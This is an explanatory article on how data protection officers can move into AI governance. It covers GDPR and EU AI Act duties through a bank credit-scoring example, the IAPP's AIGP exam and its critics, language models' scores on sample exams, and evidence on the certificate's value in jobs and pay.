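# Moving from data protection into AI governance with the IAPP's AIGP certification

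## What a data protection officer's work shares with AI compliance

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is a certificate in managing the legal and social risks of AI systems. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that sells training and certification, held the first exam in April 2024. Its older certificates cover privacy law, privacy programme management and privacy technology, and the AIGP offers people who hold them a way into a related field.

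Organisational AI governance is the set of policies, assessments and controls with which an organisation manages the AI it builds, buys or uses. Day to day, it means keeping a list of AI systems, working out which of them could hurt someone, questioning vendors, writing rules for staff and keeping evidence for a regulator. Privacy staff in Europe have done similar work for personal data since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply.

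The GDPR covers almost any use of information about identifiable people. An organisation that decides why and how to use such information (the "controller") must have a legal ground for doing so, collect no more than it needs, tell the people concerned, and assess risky uses before they start. Public bodies must also appoint a data protection officer (DPO), and so must organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The DPO advises the organisation, checks its compliance, trains staff and deals with the data protection authority. By law, the DPO reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and cannot be dismissed for doing it. The organisation remains responsible for complying with the GDPR.

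### Why AI work went to privacy teams

A privacy office already had a form that new projects had to pass, and the easiest way to review AI projects was to add questions to it. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) describes this as a common pattern. The IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and took its figures from a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Of their organisations, 77% were working on AI governance, rising to close to 90% among those already using AI.

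In a summary of the same report, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) write that privacy teams held primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, the same share as legal and compliance teams and more than IT, at 17%. The IAPP reports that 59% of privacy functions had gained additional responsibility for AI governance.

Both publishers sell to the market that the survey describes. The sample probably also leans towards privacy, since a privacy association ran the survey, and that could inflate the privacy team's share. Where the privacy team led, 67% of respondents felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. This result needs particular caution because they answered before the Act had appeared in the Official Journal, so it reflects their confidence more than their readiness. In the same survey, the two most common reasons given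 for AI governance being hard to deliver were a poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and a poor understanding of the compliance obligations, each named by 49%.

The IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024) lists subjects that the two fields share, including transparency, human oversight, individual rights and non-discrimination. It adds that the fields sometimes use the same terms in conflicting ways. Shared vocabulary can therefore make the overlap look larger than it is, so examining a single system is more informative than listing topics.

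### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank in the EU buys an AI system to score consumer loan applicants. A vendor trained the model, and the bank will feed in each applicant's income and payment history. A loan officer will see the score before deciding. The bank's DPO hears of the purchase and starts with the GDPR.

Article 6 lists six legal grounds, and the bank needs one of them for every use of the data. To score a loan applicant, it can often rely on the need to take steps before entering a contract, or on its duty under consumer-credit law to check whether borrowers can repay. Reusing old customer files to tune the vendor's model is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. This is routine work for a DPO. DPOs have also long sent questionnaires to vendors, but seldom about training data. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities agree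 common positions, advised in December 2024 that an organisation deploying a model should check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. One example it gives is the systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which includes loan scoring. The bank must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to applicants and its measures against them, and ask the DPO for advice. Anyone from a privacy office will know the procedure, but the content needs adapting. A scoring model can be secure and well documented and still be wrong more often about some groups than others, and a template written for customer databases may have no question about error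 rates.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by automated means. It allows exceptions, for instance where a contract makes automation necessary, but the person can then demand a human review and contest the result. Lenders could long argue that a credit score only helped prepare a decision that a person made later. The Court of Justice of the EU made that argument much harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Someone who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency withheld the weightings as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people may demand an explanation of the procedure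 and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

A loan officer who approves whatever the score suggests gives the bank little protection under Article 22, which the DPO knows well. But the method of checking has to change, because the paperwork no longer contains the answer. Someone has to find out how often officers depart from the score, and whether they have the time and authority to do so.

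### Where the AI Act comes in

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, while the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties according to the AI system and its use. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves most alone, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Duties also depend on role. Here the vendor is the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

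A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or because its use appears in Annex III. Point 5(b) of Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, this includes scoring for consumer credit and mortgages. It also includes scores that a credit agency produces and passes to a lender, so the deployer and the lender can be different companies. It does not include tools that only value collateral or tools that help applicants understand the form. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give further, non-exhaustive examples. A DPO who keeps the GDPR's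 register of processing activities will recognise the exercise but has to learn a different test, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

The high-risk duties do not bind the bank yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for them, and many career guides still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

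Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the remaining provisions in August 2026. Further bans, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026.

If the bank's vendor lawfully puts the system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council apply the same rule to later units of the same type and model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) Banks retrain credit models regularly, so whether the Act applies will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. In December 2026, a regulator can enforce only the GDPR steps in the file, which are also the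 steps the DPO knows best.

### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the bank will have to do, some of which is close to existing privacy work. The bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, which means adding a paragraph to a privacy notice. It must use the information the provider supplies in its DPIA. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which the DPO will have to get used to, since privacy staff usually press for earlier deletion.

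Incident reporting needs more adapting. DPOs know the GDPR's routine for data breaches, which gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authority. Article 26 of the AI Act can require action even if no data has been lost or leaked. A bank that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

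Human oversight is mostly new to a DPO, though the term is familiar. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a DPO asks whether a person took part in the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so someone must judge whether a given loan officer can tell when the model is failing. The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. That is a statistical question, and the GDPR's accuracy principle is little help with it because it concerns whether a record about a person is correct.

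Accuracy testing is also new to the DPO, but banks' credit-risk departments have validated scoring models for decades. Article 26 makes a limited allowance for this by treating a bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law as having met the duty to monitor the system. In a bank, accuracy testing will probably stay with the risk department. A retailer or housing association that buys an AI system may have no such department, so the gap in its privacy team's skills would matter more.

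Testing for bias also involves the privacy office. To learn whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original AI Act made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to deployers, on conditions that include strict necessity, proof that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, tight access controls, and deletion once the bank has corrected the bias. The record of processing must give the reasons for using the data. A data scientist can run the test, but a DPO is better placed to say whether the bank may hold the data.

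Product-safety documentation is the part of AI compliance furthest from privacy work. According to AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a provider must meet requirements on record-keeping, robustness, accuracy and security, run a quality management system, and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. For credit scoring, the provider does that assessment itself, without an outside body. Our bank only has to read the results critically. But if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider and must meet all these requirements, and a DPO's experience covers very little of that work.

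The Digital Omnibus also loosened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. The original text required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support the development of literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A DPO's tasks already include training staff, so the work is familiar. Neither version of the Article requires anyone to hold a certificate.

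### Two impact assessments

The last step before launch is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists who must do one: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The law firm Freshfields notes that a FRIA, like a DPIA, comes before first use and needs updating. The two differ in what they contain and who sees the result.

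| | DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring |
| Who does it | The controller, with the DPO's advice | The deployer; Article 27 gives the DPO no role |
| Contents | The processing and its purposes, necessity and proportionality, risks, safeguards | The process that uses the system, period and frequency of use, groups affected, specific harms, human oversight, the response if harm occurs |
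| Who sees it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, as a rule in every case |

The Digital Omnibus made it easier to build the FRIA on the DPIA. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA. The new wording lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA, and the AI Office, the Commission's body for the Act, must provide a template that allows for this. The bank can reuse its account of the data and many of the safeguards, but it will still have to consider groups as well as individuals, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes or recent immigrants with no local credit history. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page, taken from the Act's preamble, suggests involving representatives of such groups and independent experts where appropriate.

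The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and FRA (2025) reports that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess its risks to rights systematically. This is better evidence for the value of privacy experience than the IAPP's survey, because the agency does not sell a certification, but it is still indirect. The interviews suggest a shortage of people who can run a structured rights assessment. DPOs have run one kind since 2018, but it is not yet known whether they do the new kind well.

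### Advising and deciding

Article 38(6) of the GDPR limits how far a bank can put its DPO in charge of AI. A DPO may have other tasks, but the organisation must make sure that none of them creates a conflict of interest. The Court of Justice explained the test in February 2023 in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a German chip maker whose DPO also chaired the works council. It held that a conflict may exist where the DPO's other role involves determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must judge each case on its facts, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later found that the two posts did conflict.

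Data protection authorities had taken a similar position earlier. Their joint 2017 guidelines list posts that will often conflict with the DPO's, such as chief executive, head of marketing, head of human resources and head of IT. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. That decision raises a difficulty for anyone planning a combined "DPO and head of AI governance" post, because employers tend to put AI governance under compliance and risk.

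Broadly, the DPO in the credit-scoring case can review the vendor's documents, comment on the DPIA and the FRIA, train loan officers, and tell the board in writing that the system should not go live. The DPO should not choose the vendor, decide which applicant data the model uses, set the score below which the bank refuses a loan, or give the final approval for launch. Each of those choices determines why or how the bank processes personal data, and the DPO would later have to check it. Writing the whole DPIA creates a similar but milder conflict, since the law gives that job to the controller. The DPO can sit on an AI committee if the DPO advises and others vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a similar view in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, where it asked for the DPO to be involved as an adviser throughout a system's life.

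The restriction applies only to the appointed DPO. Other privacy professionals, such as privacy managers and lawyers, can take full responsibility for the AI programme, including sign-off. A serving DPO who wants that job will usually have to hand over the DPO role first.

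## What the AIGP exam tests and what its critics say

The law does not require a certificate, but in 2023 the IAPP set out to create a standard qualification for AI governance work. That June it published the first body of knowledge, the document that lists what the exam covers. Specialists in privacy, law, ethics and computer science contributed, and the IAPP reported that the large number of volunteers helped it finish the document much faster than usual. Its trainers then built the course in 17 weeks instead of the typical year or so. When the IAPP (2024) announced the exam in March 2024, more than 4,000 people had already signed up for the training. The first candidates sat the exam on 4 April 2024 at the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit.

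The IAPP has revised the content since then, cutting the original seven domains to four. Version 2.1 of the body of knowledge has applied since 2 February 2026. According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page, the main addition is AI legislation other than the EU AI Act. Version 2.1 came into use almost six months before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act's deadlines, so study material written for that version may still give the old deadlines.

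### Format, cost and renewal

The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count towards the result. It lasts 2.75 hours plus a 15-minute break, so some IAPP pages list it as three hours. Candidates submit the first half of their answers before the break and cannot go back to them.

To pass, a candidate needs 300 points on a scale from 100 to 500. After trial runs and statistical analysis, a board of experts decides how many of the 85 questions a candidate must get right. The IAPP does not publish that number, but sets it equal to 300 on the scale, so a score of 300 does not mean 60% of the answers were correct. According to the IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, every scored question counts equally and no section has its own minimum.

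The IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page lists the exam at $649 for members and $799 for everyone else, the same as in 2024. Membership costs $295 a year, so joining only for the $150 discount loses money. People who hold another IAPP certificate or are retaking the exam pay less. In its handbook for the first AIGP candidates, the IAPP (2024) set the reduced price at $475 for members and $625 for others.

The certificate lasts two years. Renewal requires 20 credits of continuing education on AI governance, plus $250 for non-members. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists the 20 credits as an annual requirement, but the store page and the 2024 handbook both give 20 for the whole term. A non-member who passes the first time and renews once will pay $1,049 over four years, not including any training or the $95 official textbook.

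The exam has no prerequisites, and the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study, or about four working days. A graduate who has never seen an impact assessment can earn the same certificate as a DPO who has written dozens.

The number of people who hold the AIGP is unclear. The IAPP reports more than 41,000 holders across all its certificates but gives no separate figure for the AIGP. *AI governance professionals*, a video by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, marked the sale of the 10,000th AIGP training course, but not everyone who buys a course passes the exam. The news site AlgeriaTech cites a 2025 IAPP report for its figure of fewer than 4,000 holders, which is second-hand and probably out of date.

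The IAPP does not publish a pass rate. *AIGP Pass Rate*, a page on the exam-preparation site aigptest.web.app, estimates that 45–55% of candidates pass at the first attempt. The estimate relies on "community data", and people who post their results online are not a random sample. The people who run the site also have a reason to make the exam look hard.

Unlike the IAPP's main privacy certificates, the AIGP is not accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists four accredited certificates: the CIPP/E and CIPP/US (the European and US versions of the privacy law certificate), the CIPM and the CIPT. In its general candidate handbook, the IAPP (2025) confirms that the AIGP is not accredited but adds that it follows the same policies. Nobody outside the IAPP has confirmed that claim. The lack of accreditation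 does not mean that the AIGP failed a check, since the privacy law certificates for Canada and Asia are not accredited either. However, a competitor, PECB (2026), obtained accreditation for its own AI certificates in August 2026.

### What the questions cover

The blueprint, which is part of the body of knowledge, sets a minimum and a maximum number of questions for each domain.

| Domain | Questions | Content |
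|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | What AI is, why it needs governance, an organisation's policies and procedures |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy law, other existing law, AI-specific law, industry standards |
| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design, data for training and testing, release and maintenance |
| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | The decision to deploy, assessment of the system, its use |

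Few of the exam's questions are about privacy law, although a privacy association wrote it. According to the blueprint, 4–6 questions cover existing privacy law, or 5–7% of those scored, and 6–8 cover AI-specific law. The other questions in Domain II, roughly nine, cover industry standards and other existing laws, such as those on discrimination and product liability. Domain III is mostly about the work of a provider, the side of the credit-scoring case that the bank's DPO knew least about.

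The exam overlaps with privacy work more than a count of legal topics suggests, because privacy staff will recognise many of the methods, such as impact assessments and vendor reviews. Marla Berry, the IAPP's training director, told members to expect themes familiar from the privacy management courses.

The study guide contains three sample questions. The first is about what makes an AI system explainable. The correct answer is that human beings can understand its input, output and functioning, and the wrong answers are that human beings have disclosed, designed or documented them. "Disclosed" will tempt candidates who have spent years writing privacy notices, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling showed that disclosure is not enough.

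Another question is further from privacy work. Candidates must select, from five items, the three that an organisation should track once a model is in production. The correct answers are data drift, data quality, and latency and computational metrics. Historical training data and internal training processes are wrong because they belong to the model's development. Data drift means that incoming data have moved away from the training data, as would happen if the bank's vendor had trained its model on salaried employees and the bank then began lending to students. There is no partial credit, so a guess succeeds one time in ten, compared with one in four on an ordinary question.

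A candidate can answer correctly without being able to measure drift or decide how much drift justifies taking a model out of service. The IAPP says most questions test the "remember/understand" and "apply/analyse" levels. These come from Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to classify learning. Its top two levels are evaluating and creating, and designing the bank's procedure for checking its loan officers would belong at the top.

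The study guide describes the certificate as evidence of "a fundamental understanding" of AI governance, which fits questions of this kind. The 2024 handbook went further, describing an exam designed to determine "professional competence and experience", but an exam that requires no experience can hardly establish that candidates have it.

### Donna Gallaher's criticism

In *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, Donna Gallaher reports that she failed twice and will not try again until the IAPP changes its approach. She is a cybersecurity executive with more than 20 years' experience and holds the CIPP/E and the CIPM, so her results are a small piece of evidence that the AIGP does more than repeat the privacy exams.

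Gallaher would fix the AIGP by teaching Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses risks as probabilities and sums of money. She co-chairs the Atlanta chapter of the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method and published her essay. Both she and the institute therefore have an interest in her conclusion, though some of her points are valid even without it.

Gallaher's main complaint is that candidates have to choose "utopian" answers over practical ones. In a scenario from her preparation, tests show that an AI system is biased against a demographic group, but the bias is within the project's acceptance limits. The approved answer was to form a committee of stakeholders and reassess the model before going ahead. Gallaher argues that a business would launch the system while investigating the bias, and that this would be right if the business had met its criteria and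 mitigated the harm to individuals. In her view, the approved answers lead to endless committees, lost savings, and staff using AI without telling the governance team. She bases this on her consulting work and gives no figures.

Candidates sign an agreement not to discuss the exam questions, so outsiders cannot check how typical the scenario is. The agreement may also partly explain why detailed criticism from named candidates is rare.

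To check the scenario against the law, suppose the bank's scoring model wrongly rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often than others, but within a limit the project team set. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a neutral-looking practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Meeting the team's limit does not satisfy that test. The bank would also have to address the risk in its DPIA.

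The AI Act's high-risk duties, once they apply in December 2027, will partly support both sides. Providers will have to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which resemble Gallaher's acceptance criteria. They will also have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. A bank that launched before investigating would be taking a serious legal risk.

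None of these laws requires a committee, though. If the bank's lawyers and statisticians had agreed on the limit beforehand and recorded why it was justified, the bank could launch without another meeting. Most of the legal objection also disappears if the company has really mitigated the harm, as Gallaher's answer requires. Her answer may well be better for a tool that transcribes meetings slightly less accurately for some accents, but the cautious answer is safer for credit scoring.

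Her second objection is to qualitative risk assessment. She says boards receive red, yellow and green charts when they need probabilities and financial projections. She cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on disclosing cybersecurity incidents, but by her own summary these cover qualitative as well as quantitative factors, and they do not deal with AI assessments. Her criticism of the charts is more convincing, because a yellow square gives a board little help in choosing between two safeguards. But FAIR's financial estimates cover the organisation's losses, whereas a DPIA or a FRIA is about harm to other people, and a bank may lose almost nothing by wrongly refusing a family a mortgage.

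Gallaher also finds the exam biased towards lawyers. Only about a quarter of the questions fall under laws, standards and frameworks, but the "best" answer to a management question may still be the one a lawyer would choose. The general handbook partly supports her, since it describes the boards that create the bodies of knowledge as groups of privacy professionals, though a wider range of people contributed to the AIGP's first version.

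She also complains about how the IAPP treats candidates. She calls the process a "black box" with automated decisions and no meaningful appeal, and says the IAPP responded to her concerns by demanding more fees. The IAPP tells candidates the percentage they got right in each domain, but not which questions they got wrong, because it keeps its questions secret to protect the exam.

The IAPP's own documents largely support Gallaher's account of appeals. Under the IAPP's *Appeals Policy* (2022), candidates could ask for a manual check of their score or challenge the content of a question. The IAPP's *Appeal Form* (2025), in force since 11 August 2025, allows people to challenge only subjective decisions against them, such as revoking a certificate for misconduct. Someone who thinks the answer key is wrong can still file a complaint, but no longer seems able to appeal on that ground. Gallaher's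 essay is undated, so it is unclear which rules applied to her. The IAPP does not appear to have answered her publicly.

### Language models and the sample exam

*Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten language models on the official sample exams for the AIGP, CIPP/US, CIPM and CIPT. The models had no search tools, reference documents or worked examples, and had to pick the best answer to each question and briefly justify it. The researchers left out one AIGP question that required putting items in order, which left 99.

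Scores on the AIGP sample ranged from 72.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to 93.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did best on this exam, averaging 89%, compared with 84–85% on each of the other three.

It is less certain how many of the ten models would have passed, because the IAPP does not disclose its threshold and the paper contains two figures for a safe pass, 83.3% and 85%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 84.8%, so either eight or nine models were clearly above the line, depending on which figure is used. The models also took a sample exam, not the real one, and the researchers bought it in April 2025, before version 2.1. All three researchers work for a company, Superset Labs. Newer models have since overtaken every model in the study and would probably do better.

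Witherspoon and colleagues also found that models with high AIGP scores tended to have high CIPP/US scores, with a correlation of 0.93, and took this as a sign that the two subjects overlap. The correlation is this high largely because of Llama 3 8B, which did badly on everything. Without it, the scores in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.73. Stronger models tend to do better on most exams, so even the lower figure is a poor measure of how much privacy knowledge helps a human candidate.

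The results raise a question about what a pass proves. An employer who trusts an exam assumes that people who know the material can probably use it, since they usually learn it through study and work. That assumption fails for a language model, which can learn the AI Act from text without ever having to tell a sales director to delay a launch. The paper acknowledges that the exams leave out much of the judgement the job requires. A pass cannot show that a person could run the bank's AI programme if it does not show that a model could.

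A supervised exam still has practical value because it shows that someone knows the basics without help. A DPO who asks a model when the high-risk duties begin may get the old date, and needs to know enough to doubt it. But recall is less useful to an employer when any colleague can look up a reasonable answer in seconds. Finding out whether loan officers ever overrule the score requires access to the records and some persistence, and a multiple-choice exam cannot test for either.

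The IAPP's own research also suggests that one general exam is limited evidence of whether someone can do a particular AI governance job. *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, September 2026) uses surveys and job profiles to sort the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. If the exam's 85 scored questions were spread evenly, each type would get about ten. A bank that needs someone to audit its scoring model would learn more from an audit the candidate has already done than from their exam result.

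## What the certificate is worth in the job market

In the largest sample of privacy jobs that researchers have checked, few employers asked for the AIGP in their adverts. If employers commonly asked for it, the certificate would be worth having regardless of how well it predicted good work.

### What employers ask for

In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 US adverts for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They used software to search the adverts for skills, laws and certificates. "Artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the adverts and "AI" in 68 job titles (6%), while the AIGP appeared 16 times.

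| Certificate | Mentions | Approximate share of adverts |
|---|---|---|
| CIPP (privacy law) | 373 | 33% |
| CIPM (privacy management) | 251 | 22% |
| CIPT (privacy technology) | 169 | 15% |
| CISSP (security) | 145 | 13% |
| CISM (security management) | 70 | 6% |
| AIGP | 16 | 1.4% |

Employers mentioned the CIPP 23 times as often as the AIGP, and a general security certificate nine times as often. Even if all 16 mentions of the AIGP came from the 68 adverts with "AI" in the title, more than three-quarters of those adverts did not mention it. The shares are approximate because the researchers used text-matching software and did not measure its error rate. The counts also include adverts that listed a certificate only as a "nice to have" alongside those that required it.

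The sample has two larger limits. The adverts date from little more than a year after the first AIGP exam, and more employers may ask for the certificate now. Yener and colleagues also searched for privacy job titles, so they missed AI governance jobs advertised under other titles. They warn against using their figures to judge the size of the AI governance job market. The AIGP could be far more common in adverts for an "AI governance lead" than for a privacy analyst.

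Other research does not fill the gap. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) starts from AI jobs instead and uses more than four million adverts, but its data stop in 2023, before the AIGP exam existed. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for demand for AI certificates of any kind in US job adverts from 2010 to 2020 and found little. Several big technology companies were selling AI certificates that they largely did not use to screen their own applicants. CSET concluded that people who earned such certificates probably already worked in related jobs, and that the certificates were most useful alongside a degree and work experience.

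GSDC's *AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 68% of adverts requesting an AI governance certificate. It covers AI risk and compliance jobs, where a higher share than in privacy is plausible. But the figure is weak evidence because GSDC sells certificates and uses the report to urge readers to start theirs "this week".

Employers put much more weight on experience in the privacy adverts. About 35% of these adverts asked for four to six years and another 29% for one to three. In several cases the employer had added AI to an existing senior post, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". *How to hire for AI governance*, by the recruitment firm Taylor Root, advises employers who need someone to get things done to look for people who have put policies, model checks or controls into practice, and not only for "theoretical fluency". Applicants for such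 posts compete mainly on past work, and the AIGP may help an employer choose between two candidates who both have that experience.

### The pay figures

Training firms often repeat that AIGP holders earn 26% more. The figure comes from an IAPP infographic, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025), which compares AIGP holders with people who have "no certifications". More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered the underlying survey in March and April 2025 (Kanthasamy and Jones, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, 2025).

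The survey's median salary for people who work only in privacy was $123,000, so a 26% raise would be about $32,000 a year. That would be an extraordinary raise for passing an exam for which the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. People would also have had to get the raise quickly, since nobody had held the certificate for much more than a year at the time of the survey.

The choice of comparison group explains part of the gap. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so at most about 370 had none, and they were spread over dozens of countries. Many AIGP holders probably also had a CIPP or CIPM, because the IAPP first sold the new exam to its existing members. In the IAPP's *2023 Salary Report Infographic* (2023), which predates the AIGP, people with one IAPP certificate earned just over 13% more than people with none, and those with several earned just over 27% more.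 An AIGP holder with both a CIPP and a CIPM might therefore have earned about 27% more than someone with no certificate before taking the exam, and one with only a CIPP about 13% more.

Country matters even more. The IAPP reports base pay of $190,000 in North America, 70% more than the $112,000 in Europe. Suppose the AIGP had no effect on pay and everyone earned the figure for their region. If 75% of AIGP holders and 30% of people without certificates lived in North America, and the rest lived in Europe, the holders would still earn 26% more on average. The real split is probably less extreme, but seniority and employer size could widen the gap in the same way.

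The survey's medians have similar problems. The median salary was $169,700 for people who worked in both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for AI governance alone and $123,000 for privacy alone. The careers guide *AI Governance Careers*, from Tech Jack Solutions, presents the $46,700 gap between the highest and lowest medians as a premium for combining the two fields. But employers tend to give a new and risky subject to people who are already senior. Chief privacy officers, whose base salary averaged $280,000 in the survey, join the "both" group when they take charge of AI, and they raise its median even if their pay stays the same.

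The median for AI governance alone may describe very few people. According to Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a privacy software vendor's summary of the full report, 36% of respondents had AI responsibilities, and 98% of those also did privacy work. That leaves about 12 people who did only AI governance. Elsewhere the summary gives 96%, which would leave about 23. Either group is too small to be a reliable guide for a privacy manager considering leaving privacy altogether.

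Kanthasamy and Jones acknowledge that their results are not meant to prove cause and effect, but they think it reasonable to conclude that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their organisations. Even if that is true, a candidate cannot infer from it what the next qualification will add.

### Who takes a certificate

Data on other AI certificates show how misleading a simple pay comparison can be. Revelio Labs' *Are AI Certifications Worth It?* (2026) uses online professional profiles to compare workers with and without AI certificates. Within the same occupation and seniority level, certificate holders earned about $8,000 more on average. The company, which sells workforce data, attributes the gap mainly to who signs up, because they were already earning more than their peers before getting certified.

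The study then compared people who changed jobs after getting a certificate between 2023 and 2025 with similar workers who had none, matching them on role, seniority, time in the job, salary, exposure to AI and US state. At the next move, pay rose by 23.4% for the certified group and 18.2% for the others. Of the certified workers, 38.9% moved to a more senior role, compared with 33.9% of the others.

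These differences are much smaller than 26%, and the certificates may not have caused them. Revelio Labs warns that its matching does not fully remove the original pay gap, and that ambition or ability could explain some of the advantage. The comparison also leaves out everyone who stayed in the same job.

The certificates were mostly for short, general courses on using AI. LinkedIn Learning issued more than 45% of them, often at no extra cost to the learner. The AIGP has a supervised exam and a narrower subject, so its effect could be larger. Revelio Labs cites a Brookings Institution working paper that found certificates raised wages only when they were relevant to the worker's occupation. By that standard, the AIGP should be more useful to a privacy manager whose employer is about to buy AI systems than to someone hoping to enter the field from an unrelated job.

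The IAPP could answer much of this question, since it runs both the exam and the salary survey. Candidates who score 295 know almost as much as those who score 305, but only the second group gets the certificate. Comparing the two groups' pay two years later would come much closer to measuring what the certificate adds to pay, although retakes would complicate the result.

### Whether the AI Act creates jobs

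Recruiters and trainers often say that regulation will increase demand. Tenth Revolution, which earns its money from recruitment, makes this argument in *New AI regulations are driving new demand for AI governance hiring* and cites the EU AI Act as the most influential example. The argument is plausible, because the GDPR created a profession by requiring many organisations to appoint a DPO. But the AI Act doesn't require an equivalent post, so employers can give the new duties to existing staff.

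The most relevant recent figures are from Axipro, a compliance consultancy. *The AI governance confidence gap*, by its chief executive (Hayat, 2026), describes a study of 3,519 AI-related LinkedIn adverts in eight EU countries in mid-2026. Axipro classed 3,004 as jobs building AI and 446 as governing it, a ratio of about seven to one. Fewer than three in ten of the governance adverts named the AI Act.

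Hayat suggests that companies may be creating these posts because their competitors have them, before working out what the law requires. Another possible explanation is that an advert need not name the law behind a job, just as an advert for a payroll manager need not name the tax code. Axipro's count of adverts that name the Act therefore probably misses some jobs that the law helped to create. Its total of 446 also includes some jobs that would exist without the Act, because Axipro counted risk and model validation jobs as governance, and banks were hiring people to validate models long before the Act.

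Sweden had 16 jobs building AI for every job governing it, France 11 and Ireland 3.5, although the same Act applies in all three. Hayat attributes Ireland's figure to US technology firms in Dublin, which brought established compliance departments with them. The differences may also arise partly because Axipro searched in English, and a French company is more likely to advertise in French for a compliance officer than for a software engineer. Healthcare and government administration, which Hayat counts among the sectors with the heaviest obligations, posted only four governance jobs each across all eight countries. If legal duties were the main reason for hiring, those sectors should have posted more.

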